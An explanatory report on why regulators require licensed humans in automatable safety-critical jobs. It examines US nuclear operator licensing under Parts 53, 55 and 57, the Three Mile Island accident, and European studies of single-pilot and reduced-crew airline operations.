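# Why regulators require licensed humans in safety-critical jobs that could be automated

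## What a licensed-human rule is and what it might be for

A licensed-human rule legally requires a person with an individual licence or certificate to operate, supervise or sign for an activity. Governments apply such rules to nuclear reactors, airliners, freight trains, prescriptions, the release of medicines and much else. Machines can now do much of the work in several of these fields, but the rules remain in force.

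Airliners have had some ability to land themselves since the 1960s. On 10 June 1965 eighty passengers flew into London Heathrow on a Trident jet of British European Airways. According to the journal note *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), they were the first in scheduled service to experience an "Autoflare" landing, in which the automatic system raises the nose just before touchdown. The Trident's Autoland equipment let crews operate in almost zero visibility, according to Airways' *World's First Automatic Landing*. Yet for US airlines "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and the copy that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026 has the same sentence. The same body of regulations lets a small charter plane carry passengers through cloud with one pilot and an autopilot, so US law does accept a machine in place of a second pilot, but only on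 some aircraft.

### Four forms of rule

Legislators write these requirements in four ways, and one job often falls under several at once.

A minimum-crew rule sets how many people must be present. The airline rule is of this type. If the regulations require two functions that each need a certificate, one airman doing both at the same time does not satisfy them.

An individual operating licence determines who may work the controls. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for reactor staff, prohibits anyone from doing an operator's job without a licence from the Commission. "Controls" here means apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away.

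Some rules require a licensed person to supervise other people's work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, issues a separate senior operator licence for directing other operators. Supervision can also substitute for the worker's own licence. An unlicensed trainee may operate a reactor's controls if a licensed operator is present and directs the work, and an unlicensed worker may load fuel if a senior operator directs the work in person.

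When a rule requires a signature, the licensed person may never touch the machine. A batch of medicine cannot leave the warehouse, and a repaired aircraft cannot fly, until a licensed person signs its release.

The form of a licensed-human rule matters a good deal once work is automated. A minimum-crew rule still applies however little the crew has left to do. A signature rule lets a factory automate everything before the signature. A requirement that operators be licensed is weaker, because it covers people who manipulate controls. In a plant where nobody did that, it would apply to no one unless a separate rule required somebody to be present.

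### What a licence adds to a job

Careful employers test and retrain their staff, but when a job requires a licence, the employer no longer decides alone who is qualified to do it. To become a reactor operator in the United States, a person must pass a written examination and an operating test, and must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations on the plant or on a simulator that models it. Applicants who fail must wait two months before reapplying after the first failure, six months after the second, and two years after each later one. A physician examines every operator every two years. Refresher training runs in cycles of at most 24 months, with a new written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour ones) in a quarter loses active status, and regains it only after 40 hours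 under another licence holder's direction.

The licence also places duties on the individual operator rather than on the plant. The operator must report a felony conviction to the Commission within 30 days, take part in drug and alcohol testing, and obey the Commission's orders. The Commission can revoke the licence for a false statement in the application, for breach of its conditions, or for any conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation.

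The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets licensing standards for flight crew, describes the human being as "the vital link in operational safety" and also as the most variable one. ICAO's *Personnel Training and Licensing* accordingly presents the regular medical examination as an early warning of incapacity. In the foreword to its licensing manual, reproduced by GlobalSpec, ICAO calls staff competence the essential guarantee of safety "as long as air travel depends on qualified pilots" or other personnel. These are good reasons to license the people who do the job, but they are easily mistaken for reasons to require that people do it.

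Licensing can impose a sanction that follows a person to the next job, which an employer cannot do alone, but licensing does not guarantee that the sanction will follow. American states license doctors separately, and in the *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* the US Congress found a national need to stop incompetent physicians from moving between states without anyone discovering their record. The Act requires state medical boards to report every suspension or revocation for reasons of competence or conduct. Hospitals must check each doctor's record on appointment and every two years afterwards. If a hospital fails to check, a court hearing a malpractice case presumes that it knew what had been reported. This law led to the National Practitioner Data Bank.

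The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has a similar system for pilots. Under a rule published in the Federal Register, *Pilot Records Database* (2021), it set up a database that keeps records for the life of the pilot. With stated exceptions, a new employer must evaluate a pilot's records in the database before the pilot starts work, according to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations.

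Reactor operators' licences are unusual because they cover one facility and expire when the operator's job there ends. People expect licensing to make it easier for professionals to refuse unsafe orders, since it gives them standing independent of their employer. This benefit is probably weaker for reactor operators, because one who loses the job for refusing an order also loses the licence.

### Five candidate purposes

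Regulators who require a licensed human seldom explain clearly what that person is supposed to contribute. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of people placed inside automated decisions, lists nine possible roles for the human and finds that policymakers rarely say which they intend. In safety-critical work, five purposes cover most of what the human might be there to do.

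The most obvious purpose of a licensed-human rule is to catch errors. The person notices when the machine has gone wrong or stopped working, and corrects it or shuts it down. Crootof and colleagues treat correction and emergency backstop as separate roles, but in a cockpit or a control room the same person usually fills both.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that skilled people use but cannot fully write down. On this account the licensed human supplies something that never got into the machine, and so copes with cases its designers did not foresee. Crootof and colleagues have a medical example close to this: software may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusion is available, while the physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. (A programmer could add that particular fact, so the argument is stronger where nobody could have.)

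Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for an outcome and bear penalties for it. Naming a licence holder gives courts and regulators someone they can hold responsible, and gives that person a reason to take care.

A licensed-human rule might serve legitimacy, which is acceptance by those affected that a decision was made by someone with the right to make it. A human can give reasons and hear objections, and some people believe that leaving a grave decision about a person to a machine is an affront to dignity. Legitimacy could justify requiring a human even where the machine is more accurate.

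The last purpose is protecting an occupation's jobs and pay. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, because the worker has to be present but hardly has to perform well. A rule meant to benefit workers may help or harm passengers or patients.

These purposes get mixed up, sometimes deliberately. As Crootof and colleagues point out, people often present job protection as error-catching, since any profession can argue that it catches mistakes. The pilots' union ALPA, for example, has members to protect, and it argues in *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* that single-pilot flying would eliminate the extra crew members who let pilots rest on long flights. The point about fatigue may still be right, and it needs testing on its own merits.

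A rule that holds a human accountable can also supply someone to blame without making anyone more careful. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A person without those is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, whom they cite, call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that others designed. In 2017 the US destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen realising, and the on-screen notice was too small to catch their attention. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls such treatment "scapegoating" and argues that failures in these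 arrangements are often outside the human's control.

### Reading the exceptions

The stated reason for a rule may not be its real purpose, so for every case this report considers the stated reason, the exceptions, and what an operator would have to show before the law would allow the job to be done without a licensed human. If proof of safety would end the requirement, the rule serves safety; otherwise, it serves some other purpose, at least in part.

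The charter-plane exception is nearly an equivalence test, meaning a rule that lets an operator drop a required human if it shows that the result is at least as safe. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a charter or commuter aircraft carrying passengers must have a second in command when flying on instruments. Since 1978 an operator has been able to apply to use an autopilot in that pilot's place. The FAA must find that the autopilot can maintain flight and manoeuvre the aircraft about all three axes, and the operator must show "to the satisfaction of the Administrator" that flights using it can be conducted safely. This is a little looser than an equivalence test because the operator does not have to show that flights are as safe as with two pilots.

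The exception that lets an operator fly with an autopilot instead of a second pilot is also an ordinary part of the rule. FAA inspectors had been recording these approvals as deviations from the regulations until the agency told them in *N 8900.282* (2015) that no deviation was necessary. But the exception does not extend beyond its terms. When one operator asked whether using it also removed the duty to carry a cockpit voice recorder, the FAA answered that it did not.

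The exception does not cover aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, which must have a second in command whatever their autopilot can do. That limit is still in the eCFR. Aircraft in Category II operations must also have a second in command. These operations are approaches in poor visibility, the conditions for which engineers developed automatic landing. By contrast, the general operating rules in the eCFR let a person fly any airplane certificated for one pilot without a second.

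Adding a tenth seat to an aircraft does not make its autopilot less reliable, so a limit based on seats must have some other reason. It may protect jobs. It may also be a safety measure, because more people would die in a crash and the regulator wants a wider margin. Or officials may have doubted that anyone could produce convincing proof of the autopilot's reliability, and preferred a number that an inspector can check by counting. If a rule makes no allowance for such proof, the machine's demonstrated performance does not decide whether a human is required. Identifying what does takes further evidence, from the rule's history or from who lobbied for it.

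Some exceptions explicitly combine safety with other purposes. The NRC may exempt anyone from its operator rules if the exemption is lawful, will not endanger life or property, and is "otherwise in the public interest", so proof of safety is necessary but not sufficient.

What an operator would need to show depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What the person must have to serve it | What would justify dropping the person |
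|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Power to change the outcome, and time to use it | Evidence of no more accidents without the person, rare failures included |
| Tacit knowledge | Experience that the machine lacks | Machine performance that holds up in cases nobody wrote down |
| Accountability | Real control over what happens | Another party, such as the manufacturer, able to answer and pay |
| Legitimacy | Understanding of the decision and the ability to explain it | Acceptance by those affected |
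| Protecting an occupation | Presence | A political decision or a bargain with the workers |

### What "technically feasible" can mean

Arguments about dropping the human usually turn on whether automation is technically feasible, and people use the phrase in three senses.

In the weakest sense, the machine works in normal conditions. The Trident met that standard in 1965.

In a stricter sense, a job can be automated only if the system also copes with rare failures, including its own. The US criteria for setting an aircraft's minimum crew, as CustomsMobile reprints them, are largely about such failures. They cover the extra workload of an emergency that may lead to other emergencies, and how far the aircraft's systems can isolate a fault automatically so that the crew need not act to keep hydraulic or electric power to the flight controls. Reactor training also emphasises failures. The NRC's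 standard refresher programme lists 27 manoeuvres and events, of which six are routine, such as starting up and changing power. The other 21 are faults, shutdowns and accidents, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. On this view, even if a reactor runs itself for a year without incident, the operator is there to handle such events.

In the strictest sense, a job could be automated only once someone has shown that a machine can do it, which could be years after the machine becomes good enough. The charter-plane exception, for example, requires that the autopilot be capable of flying the aircraft and, separately, that the operator satisfy the regulator that the operation is safe.

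The delay comes from the number of flights needed to show that a system is safe. If a system fails catastrophically with probability *p* on each flight, the chance of seeing *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident from flight records alone that *p* is below some target, an operator needs a number of failure-free flights equal to about 3 divided by that target. For a target of one in a million, that is three million flights. But a rule that requires a second pilot on every flight prevents anyone from making those flights without one. The evidence has to come from simulators, engineering analysis, smaller aircraft, or flights on which the second pilot did nothing, and each of these can be challenged because it differs from the operation being assessed.

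## Reactor operators: from licensed control rooms to reactors that need no human action

The requirement for licensed reactor operators comes from section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set uniform conditions for licensing the operators of each class of nuclear facility, decide what qualifications they need, and issue their licences. The Act defines an operator as any individual who manipulates the controls, whether or not safety depends on what that individual does. This definition caused no difficulty while every commercial reactor relied on its crew. Engineers are now designing reactors that should stay safe without human action, so the NRC has had to work out what purpose an operator's licence serves in such a plant.

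### Who must be in the control room today

For existing plants, the NRC implements section 107 through Part 55 of its regulations, which requires the examinations, control manipulations and two-yearly medicals described earlier. The company that runs the plant must request the tests for a candidate and certify that it needs another operator. The candidate's health must not lead to "operational errors endangering public health and safety". If a doctor finds a problem, the NRC may still grant a licence with conditions that accommodate it.

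Part 55 governs who may operate a reactor, and 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets how many licensed people each shift must have, based on the number of reactors and control rooms. A site with one reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while the reactor is running, and one of each when it is shut down. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators, so the crew grows more slowly than the number of reactors. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls.

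This rule sets a minimum crew, so a company that thinks its design needs fewer people has to ask for an exemption. Large plants can afford the crew more easily than small ones. Covering every hour of the week takes about five crews, or at least 20 licensed people for a single reactor. With 20 licence holders, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 50 megawatts of electricity per licence holder, while a 5-megawatt microreactor would produce a quarter of a megawatt.

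### What the operators did at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to let off pressure then stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor system. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

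Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and it was rising even as the system as a whole lost water. Their training had warned them against letting the tank fill completely, so they cut the pumps back. The core boiled dry in places and about half of it melted. A supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve, and the crew closed a backup valve behind it about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began.

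The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. It also blamed poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room. The automatic system had responded correctly and the crew overrode it, but a person looking at the problem afresh then found the fault that the instruments had hidden. The accident therefore offers evidence both for and against human operators. It is only one case, though, and no comparable inquiry has examined the many faults that crews correct before they cause a meltdown.

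Regulators responded by asking for better-trained people and more of them. The NRC created the shift technical advisor, an engineer on each shift. The NRC (2026) later described the advisor's original purpose as helping the crew recognise, diagnose and respond to abnormal conditions. The staffing table also dates from these years, and plants had to comply with it from January 1984. Congress told the NRC in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 to write regulations for training operators, supervisors and technicians, and the NRC rewrote Part 55 in 1987.

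The instruments changed too. The NRC's *Subpart F* (2021), an early draft of staffing rules for new reactors, carries over several requirements that the agency adopted after the accident, including a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed and an automatic indication that a safety system is out of action. The second would also have helped in 1979, because someone had left two valves closed in the backup feedwater lines and the crew took eight minutes to notice.

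### Part 53 and the five criteria

All of these reforms were based on the assumption that a reactor needs a competent crew in an accident. Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors, instead requires each applicant to show whether its reactor does. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, the rule took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional, and *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes it as open to existing reactor technologies as well as new ones. Instead of following the fixed staffing table, an applicant proposes a staffing plan for its design, and the NRC decides whether to approve it.

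The plan depends heavily on credited human actions, meaning the actions by people that a safety analysis counts on to prevent or limit an accident. A plant whose analysis needs them is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators need individual licences much like those under Part 55. A plant whose analysis does not need them can qualify as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". Section 53.800, reproduced in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, sets five criteria, and a plant must meet them all:

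1. The plant meets the NRC's limits on radiation dose and its other safety performance criteria without relying on human action to mitigate an event.
2. The risk assessment, which works through possible accidents and how likely they are, gives acceptable results for the events analysed, again without human action.
3. The designers have divided the work between people, automation and physical features in such a way that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
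4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human error cannot disable, and that do not need a person to work them by hand when equipment fails.
5. Defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that no single one has to work, is adequate without any important human action.

A plant that needs no help from its crew could still be vulnerable to a crew member who turns off the wrong pump. The criterion on human error covers this case by treating the operator as a hazard to protect against, as operators arguably were at Three Mile Island.

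An earlier wording of the NRC's defence-in-depth criterion seemed to require every layer to work without people, which one commenter called "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The NRC agreed and limited the criterion to important human actions, partly because it did not want to discourage useful contributions by operators. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a time limit, at first seven days and then 72 hours, after which a plant could count on people again, but the NRC refused. The design has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. The test does not cover what people do afterwards.

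Another commenter wanted "digital software/controls" added to the ways of protecting a plant against human error. The NRC refused because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms", such as inherent physical features or purpose-built engineered protections. In the same set of replies, it left applicants free to use automation to help meet the criteria. The 2021 draft had raised a stricter option that would have given no credit to active engineered systems, but the final rule did not adopt it. An applicant can therefore use software for safety in a self-reliant plant, but cannot rely on software alone to prove that nobody can defeat the plant's protections.

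To decide whether a plant qualifies for the lighter treatment, the NRC mainly considers "whether the operator is relied upon for safe operation" in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Even a highly automated plant does not qualify if someone must turn one valve by hand in a rare accident. A plant with manual controls may qualify if its core cools without them.

### Two reactors put through the criteria

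The NRC decides whether a plant is self-reliant when it approves the plant's operating licence, so the following example is a reasoned illustration, not an official finding. It uses two designs: a conventional pressurised-water reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, and a hypothetical helium-cooled microreactor that produces 10 megawatts and uses fuel particles sealed in ceramic.

Much of the difference between them comes from decay heat, which radioactive material in the fuel goes on releasing after the chain reaction stops. A common approximation gives the fraction of full power still being released *t* seconds after shutdown, following *T* seconds of operation, as

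0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

After a year of operation, decay heat is about 1.1 per cent of full thermal power one hour after shutdown and 0.5 per cent after a day. The large reactor must therefore shed about 32 megawatts after an hour and 14 megawatts after a day, which requires a steady supply of water and a way to move it. The microreactor must shed about 110 kilowatts after an hour and 47 kilowatts after a day. A small core also has more surface area relative to its volume, so this heat can pass through the vessel wall into the surrounding air or ground without a pump.

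| Criterion | Conventional pressurised-water reactor | Passively cooled microreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits and safety criteria | Fails: operators must deal with a broken steam generator tube | Passes if the fuel stays cool enough to hold its radioactive material |
| Risk assessment | Fails: some accident sequences need manual cooling | Passes only if rare events, such as a flood or a blocked air passage, give acceptable results |
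| Division of functions | Fails: people have safety functions | Passes if physical effects and automatic devices handle both shutdown and cooling |
| Human error and manual backup | Fails: a crew can turn off emergency cooling | The hardest to show, because maintenance errors count |
| Defence in depth | Fails: later layers depend on the crew | Passes if a further layer also works without important human action |

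A pressurised-water reactor passes its heat to the steam generators through thousands of thin metal tubes. If one breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side of the plant and can escape from there to the atmosphere. Operators must work out which steam generator is leaking, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor until the leak stops. The safety analysis assumes they will do this in time. In many plants, they must also switch the emergency pumps to another water source when the storage tank runs low after a large leak. If all feedwater fails, the crew's remaining way to cool the core is to manually open relief valves and pump water through it.

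Some newer pressurised-water reactors come closer. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to go 72 hours after an accident without operator action. Such a plant could pass only if it had reached its defined end state by then, because the NRC gives no credit for the 72 hours alone.

The microreactor's result is also less secure than its small size suggests. In many designs, the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, which limits a runaway without human action. But the effect reverses as the core cools, and the chain reaction can start again unless control rods or drums move into place and stay there. The applicant must show that they will do so without human action. It must also consider mistakes such as leaving a cover over the cooling duct after an inspection or installing a part the wrong way round. Software that checks for such mistakes would not be enough, though a duct that is physically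 impossible to cover might be.

A commenter asked more generally how the NRC could know how much diversity and redundancy is enough, given that risk assessments have limited capabilities and incomplete lists of scenarios. The agency answered that it would judge defence in depth separately for each application. That is probably the only practical answer, but a finding that a plant needs no human action could still be wrong if the analysts missed something that could go wrong.

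### A licence without an application

A plant that passes still has operators, and section 53.745 still requires them to hold an NRC licence. These "generally licensed reactor operators" do not apply for the licence or receive a letter granting it. The NRC explained that the Part 53 rule itself licenses anyone who holds a post that requires a licence and has satisfied the requirements. In practice, the employer selects, trains and examines the operators under a programme the NRC has approved.

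Generally licensed operators have no explicit medical requirement, although drug, alcohol and other fitness-for-duty rules apply. Their licences need no renewal, whereas individually issued ones expire after six years. The NRC approves the examination process but does not have to approve each examination in advance, and operators may maintain their proficiency on a simulator. The plant sends the NRC a list of their names once a year. In its analysis of the proposed rule, the NRC estimated that a facility using generally licensed operators would save about two million dollars.

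A generally licensed operator still works the controls, may direct other operators if qualified, and can oversee the movement of fuel. The operator must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever he or she is working. One commenter imagined an unlicensed person choosing among preset "states" or "modes" while the reactor handled everything else automatically. The NRC said this might be allowed if the person did not touch anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect the chain reaction.

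One commenter on the arrangement objected that the new operators should be licensed and meet the same medical standards as other operators. The NRC replied that they do hold a licence, and that strict medical rules make sense only for people with a role in safety functions. Another commenter argued that requiring plant simulators is excessive if operators have no safety functions. In response, the NRC still required Commission approval of the training programme, because it considers that approval necessary for uniform licensing conditions.

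The NRC itself says these operators have "minimal safety impact", so the case for licensing them to catch errors is weak, at least for accidents that the analysis covers. The licence mainly adds a small measure of accountability, since the NRC knows who the operators are and can suspend one without penalising the rest.

For accidents that the analysis missed, Part 53 requires every plant, self-reliant or not, to have an engineer available to its operators, though not necessarily on site. The role succeeds that of the shift technical advisor, but its purpose is now to provide technical support when something happens that neither training nor procedures cover. It is the clearest case in the reactor rules of keeping a human for tacit knowledge. The industry wanted to drop the requirement for a four-year degree, arguing that the training improvements made after Three Mile Island give a better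 foundation for critical thinking. The NRC kept the requirement based on a 1989 policy statement, which argued that people with technical degrees can draw on deeper knowledge when they face a novel incident. That is plausible, but the agency's reply did not compare how graduates and non-graduates had performed.

### Why the NRC gave up unlicensed operators

The NRC's October 2021 draft went further and would have let plants that needed no human action to mitigate an event use "certified operators", whom the Commission would not have licensed. These operators would have worked the controls and taken over the administrative duties of senior operators. The Commission would have approved and inspected their training, and the requirements would have fallen between those for licensed operators and those for the staff who work other plant equipment.

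The final rule omits certified operators, very likely because of section 107 of the Atomic Energy Act. In a note in the 2021 draft, NRC staff had raised the question of whether the agency needed to define a class of facilities "consistent with sections 106 and 107" so that it could set uniform licensing conditions within that class. The final rule does so, describing a self-reliant plant as being "of a class" based on similar operating and technical characteristics. After the NRC published the proposed rule in October 2024, a commenter suggested accepting plants' own certification of their operators. The NRC replied in March 2026 that this "would not be authorized" under the Act. The NRC was answering a new proposal and did not explain what had happened to the earlier one, so the link is an inference, but the legal objection applies equally to both.

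The general licence looks like a way of satisfying the statute with as few requirements as possible. The NRC could reduce the medical checks, paperwork and examinations because Congress had let it decide the conditions for a licence, but it still had to require a licence for anyone working the controls. The equivalence test for train crews lets a company drop the licensed human by proving safety, whereas proving that a plant is safe under the five criteria changes only the kind of licence its operators need. The requirement would disappear only if Congress amended the Act or designers built a reactor whose controls nobody manipulates.

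As worded, section 107 would not require a reactor that needs no human action to have an operator. The NRC's own regulations require somebody to be present or watching, and the agency can change them.

### Microreactors run from somewhere else

The NRC is now considering such changes for the smallest reactors. On 1 May 2026 it published another set of proposed rules, Part 57, in the Federal Register as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Developers want to build these reactors in factories and deploy them in fleets, which the older rules did not anticipate, as the law firm Orrick explains in *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026).

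Part 57 does not appear to be final as of early December 2026, although an executive order of May 2025 set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency completed a different rule on 22 October, on the use of government test data, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations finalised under that order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal at that point. The agency had also issued the proposal about two months later than the order required.

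The Part 57 proposal also contains a "general license" that would let a company begin certain construction work before it receives a construction permit, if the NRC has already approved the same design in an earlier case. This differs from the general licence in Part 53, which covers people who work the controls. The Part 57 proposal covers operators in their own subpart, which the summary in the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes as adjusting staffing and qualifications to reflect the smaller role that operators may have.

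Applicants under Part 57 could include remote or autonomous operation in their designs. The NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a staff planning document, distinguishes the two. In remote operation, people receive information and send control signals from outside the site, possibly for several plants at once. An autonomous plant can run and perform its safety functions without a human operator, even when communications fail, and can compensate for its own faults. Remote operation keeps the licensed operator but adds a communications link that can break or be attacked, which is presumably why the staff listed cybersecurity among the things their guidance on remote operation depends on. An autonomous plant relies less on that link for safety, but its designer has to foresee more of what could go wrong.

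The proposal would extend limits on working hours to people who operate or maintain safety-significant equipment remotely. Like Part 53, it would also reduce the NRC's checks on workers at plants that depend less on them, in this case by relaxing the fitness-for-duty rules. A company could write its own programme if its reactor needed no operator action to stay within a set safety criterion, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could push it past that criterion.

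Checks on workers' fitness for duty that work in a staff of hundreds may not work with a handful, even if each remaining person is just as competent. The NRC notes that plants rely on workers to notice when a colleague is unfit, and that a few people in an isolated place may be reluctant to speak up against the group. It suggests that outsiders could watch by video. It also notes that random drug tests are easier to predict when there are only a few people to pick from, so small sites might have to pool their workers with those of other companies.

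One operator may look after several reactors even before Part 57 takes effect. In its replies on Part 53, the NRC said that an operator could hold a licence covering all of a single company's comparable units, even if they are in different places. It declined to license people for a reactor model regardless of company, because two companies with the same model may have different procedures, training and chains of command. An operator who moved to another company would have to qualify again.

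How many reactors one person should watch depends on whether any of them need human action. If none do, the number has little effect on safety, and the company can choose it for convenience. If some do, the danger is an event that affects many reactors at once, such as an earthquake, a widespread power failure or a cyberattack, because an operator who can easily handle one alarm may then face twenty. Regulators would have to judge the staffing plan by the workload during such an event, even though the operator would have very little to do on almost all other days.

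## Airline pilots: why two are still required

An automatic system that replaces an airline pilot must be able to finish the flight. If the pilots can no longer fly, the system has to keep the airliner in the air, choose an airport and land there, whereas a reactor that needs no human action only has to shut down and stay cool until help arrives.

Section 121.385 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airlines to use at least two pilots. Its European counterpart, ORO.FC.200, requires two pilots on commercial flights if the aircraft is a turbojet or has more than nine passenger seats, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has nevertheless certified several small jets, including the HondaJet, for one pilot if specified equipment is working. So the agency accepts that one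 person can fly some jets.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives the number of possible deaths as a main reason for treating large aircraft differently. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aircraft. This supports reading the American ten-seat limit as a wider safety margin, although the explanation comes from the researchers, not the legislators. Repealing ORO.FC.200 alone would not allow one pilot, because a separate certification rule requires the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew can handle the workload, including command decisions.

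### What aircraft can already do by themselves

Airline crews routinely use automatic landing in fog. They set it up, watch it and take over if it fails. The system usually depends on radio signals from equipment beside the runway. In 2020 Airbus finished trials in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image recognition instead. Of more than 500 flights, about 450 gathered video to develop the software. Six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings on each. Test pilots were on board throughout. The 30 landings show the method works in good conditions, but they are far too few to prove a very low accident rate.

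Some small aircraft can land without any help from a pilot. Garmin's Autoland, which the US regulator first certified in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button, or automatically when the pilot seems unable to fly. It then picks an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops the engine. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado and the system landed it near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they chose to let the system finish.

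An emergency system in a small aircraft is worth having if it does better than a passenger who cannot fly, but a system that replaced an airline's second pilot would have to do as well as a trained professional already in the cockpit.

### The European study

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA about flying large airliners with fewer pilots, and the agency commissioned a study from a consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. The consortium issued its final reports in June 2025. They cover two concepts:

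- In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both are on duty for take-off and landing. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then carry fewer.
- In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot flies the aircraft from take-off to landing and there is no other pilot on board.

For each concept, the researchers asked whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots. But even on today's two-pilot flights, sometimes only one pilot is alert. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new concept would extend the time one pilot spends alone to about two and a half hours.

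Rutten and colleagues compared how one pilot and two pilots would cope with events a crew may face, such as a fire, a fuel leak or an unruly passenger. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a survey with 6,300 usable responses from pilots, and two simulator experiments.

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an A350 simulator. One pilot left the cockpit and the other flew alone until something went wrong. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after being called, but was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess.

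In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill, partly recovered and then had a heart attack. Pilots flying alone gave the mental demand a median rating of 3.0 out of 10. In the second, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other, and the median rose to 7.9. Ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from zero, given by two of the nine pilots, to the maximum of 10, given by two others.

The mistakes are more informative than the ratings. One pilot headed for Lisbon, and learned that the airport had closed only when he explained his plan to the returning captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because the disconnection set off a second warning. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying alone began a diversion before the captain could take full part in the decision. Four of those crews later chose a different airport.

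The 15-minute rule did not work well either. The returning pilots broke it in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones. A pilot who waited for the captain kept flying towards Iceland with a double failure, moving further from the airports in Britain.

No crew flew either scenario with both pilots present from the start, so the experiment showed how things can go wrong for one pilot but not how much better two would have done.

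The other experiment tested sleep and fatigue. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. They had planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator, but recruited only five, for one visit each. For three crews, an airport closure cut the rest period short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews finished the rest period and had the same fire about 40 minutes later.

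Four of the five pilots flying alone reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Their fatigue was probably worse than it would be on many flights, because they had arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average and could not have coffee.

The results for the fire were less alarming. Crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, against 0.9 minutes for the others. They took longer to clear the warning completely (6.1 minutes against 2.3), but the researchers did not consider that step urgent, and one slow crew accounted for much of the gap. In one crew, the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act and the captain did both jobs.

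### The hazards that the researchers could not offset

The hardest problem is noticing that the only pilot awake has become incapacitated. A colleague in the next seat can notice without special equipment. In a 1971 simulator study that the consortium cites, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. A heart monitor may detect a cardiac arrest but miss confusion. Software that looks for strange control inputs has little data during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods. Making a sensor more sensitive produces more false alarms, and European privacy law restricts the use of pilots' medical data. Cabin crew could check on the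 pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

According to earlier research, sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes, which is a problem if the lone pilot needs help quickly. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would be worse, because the sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

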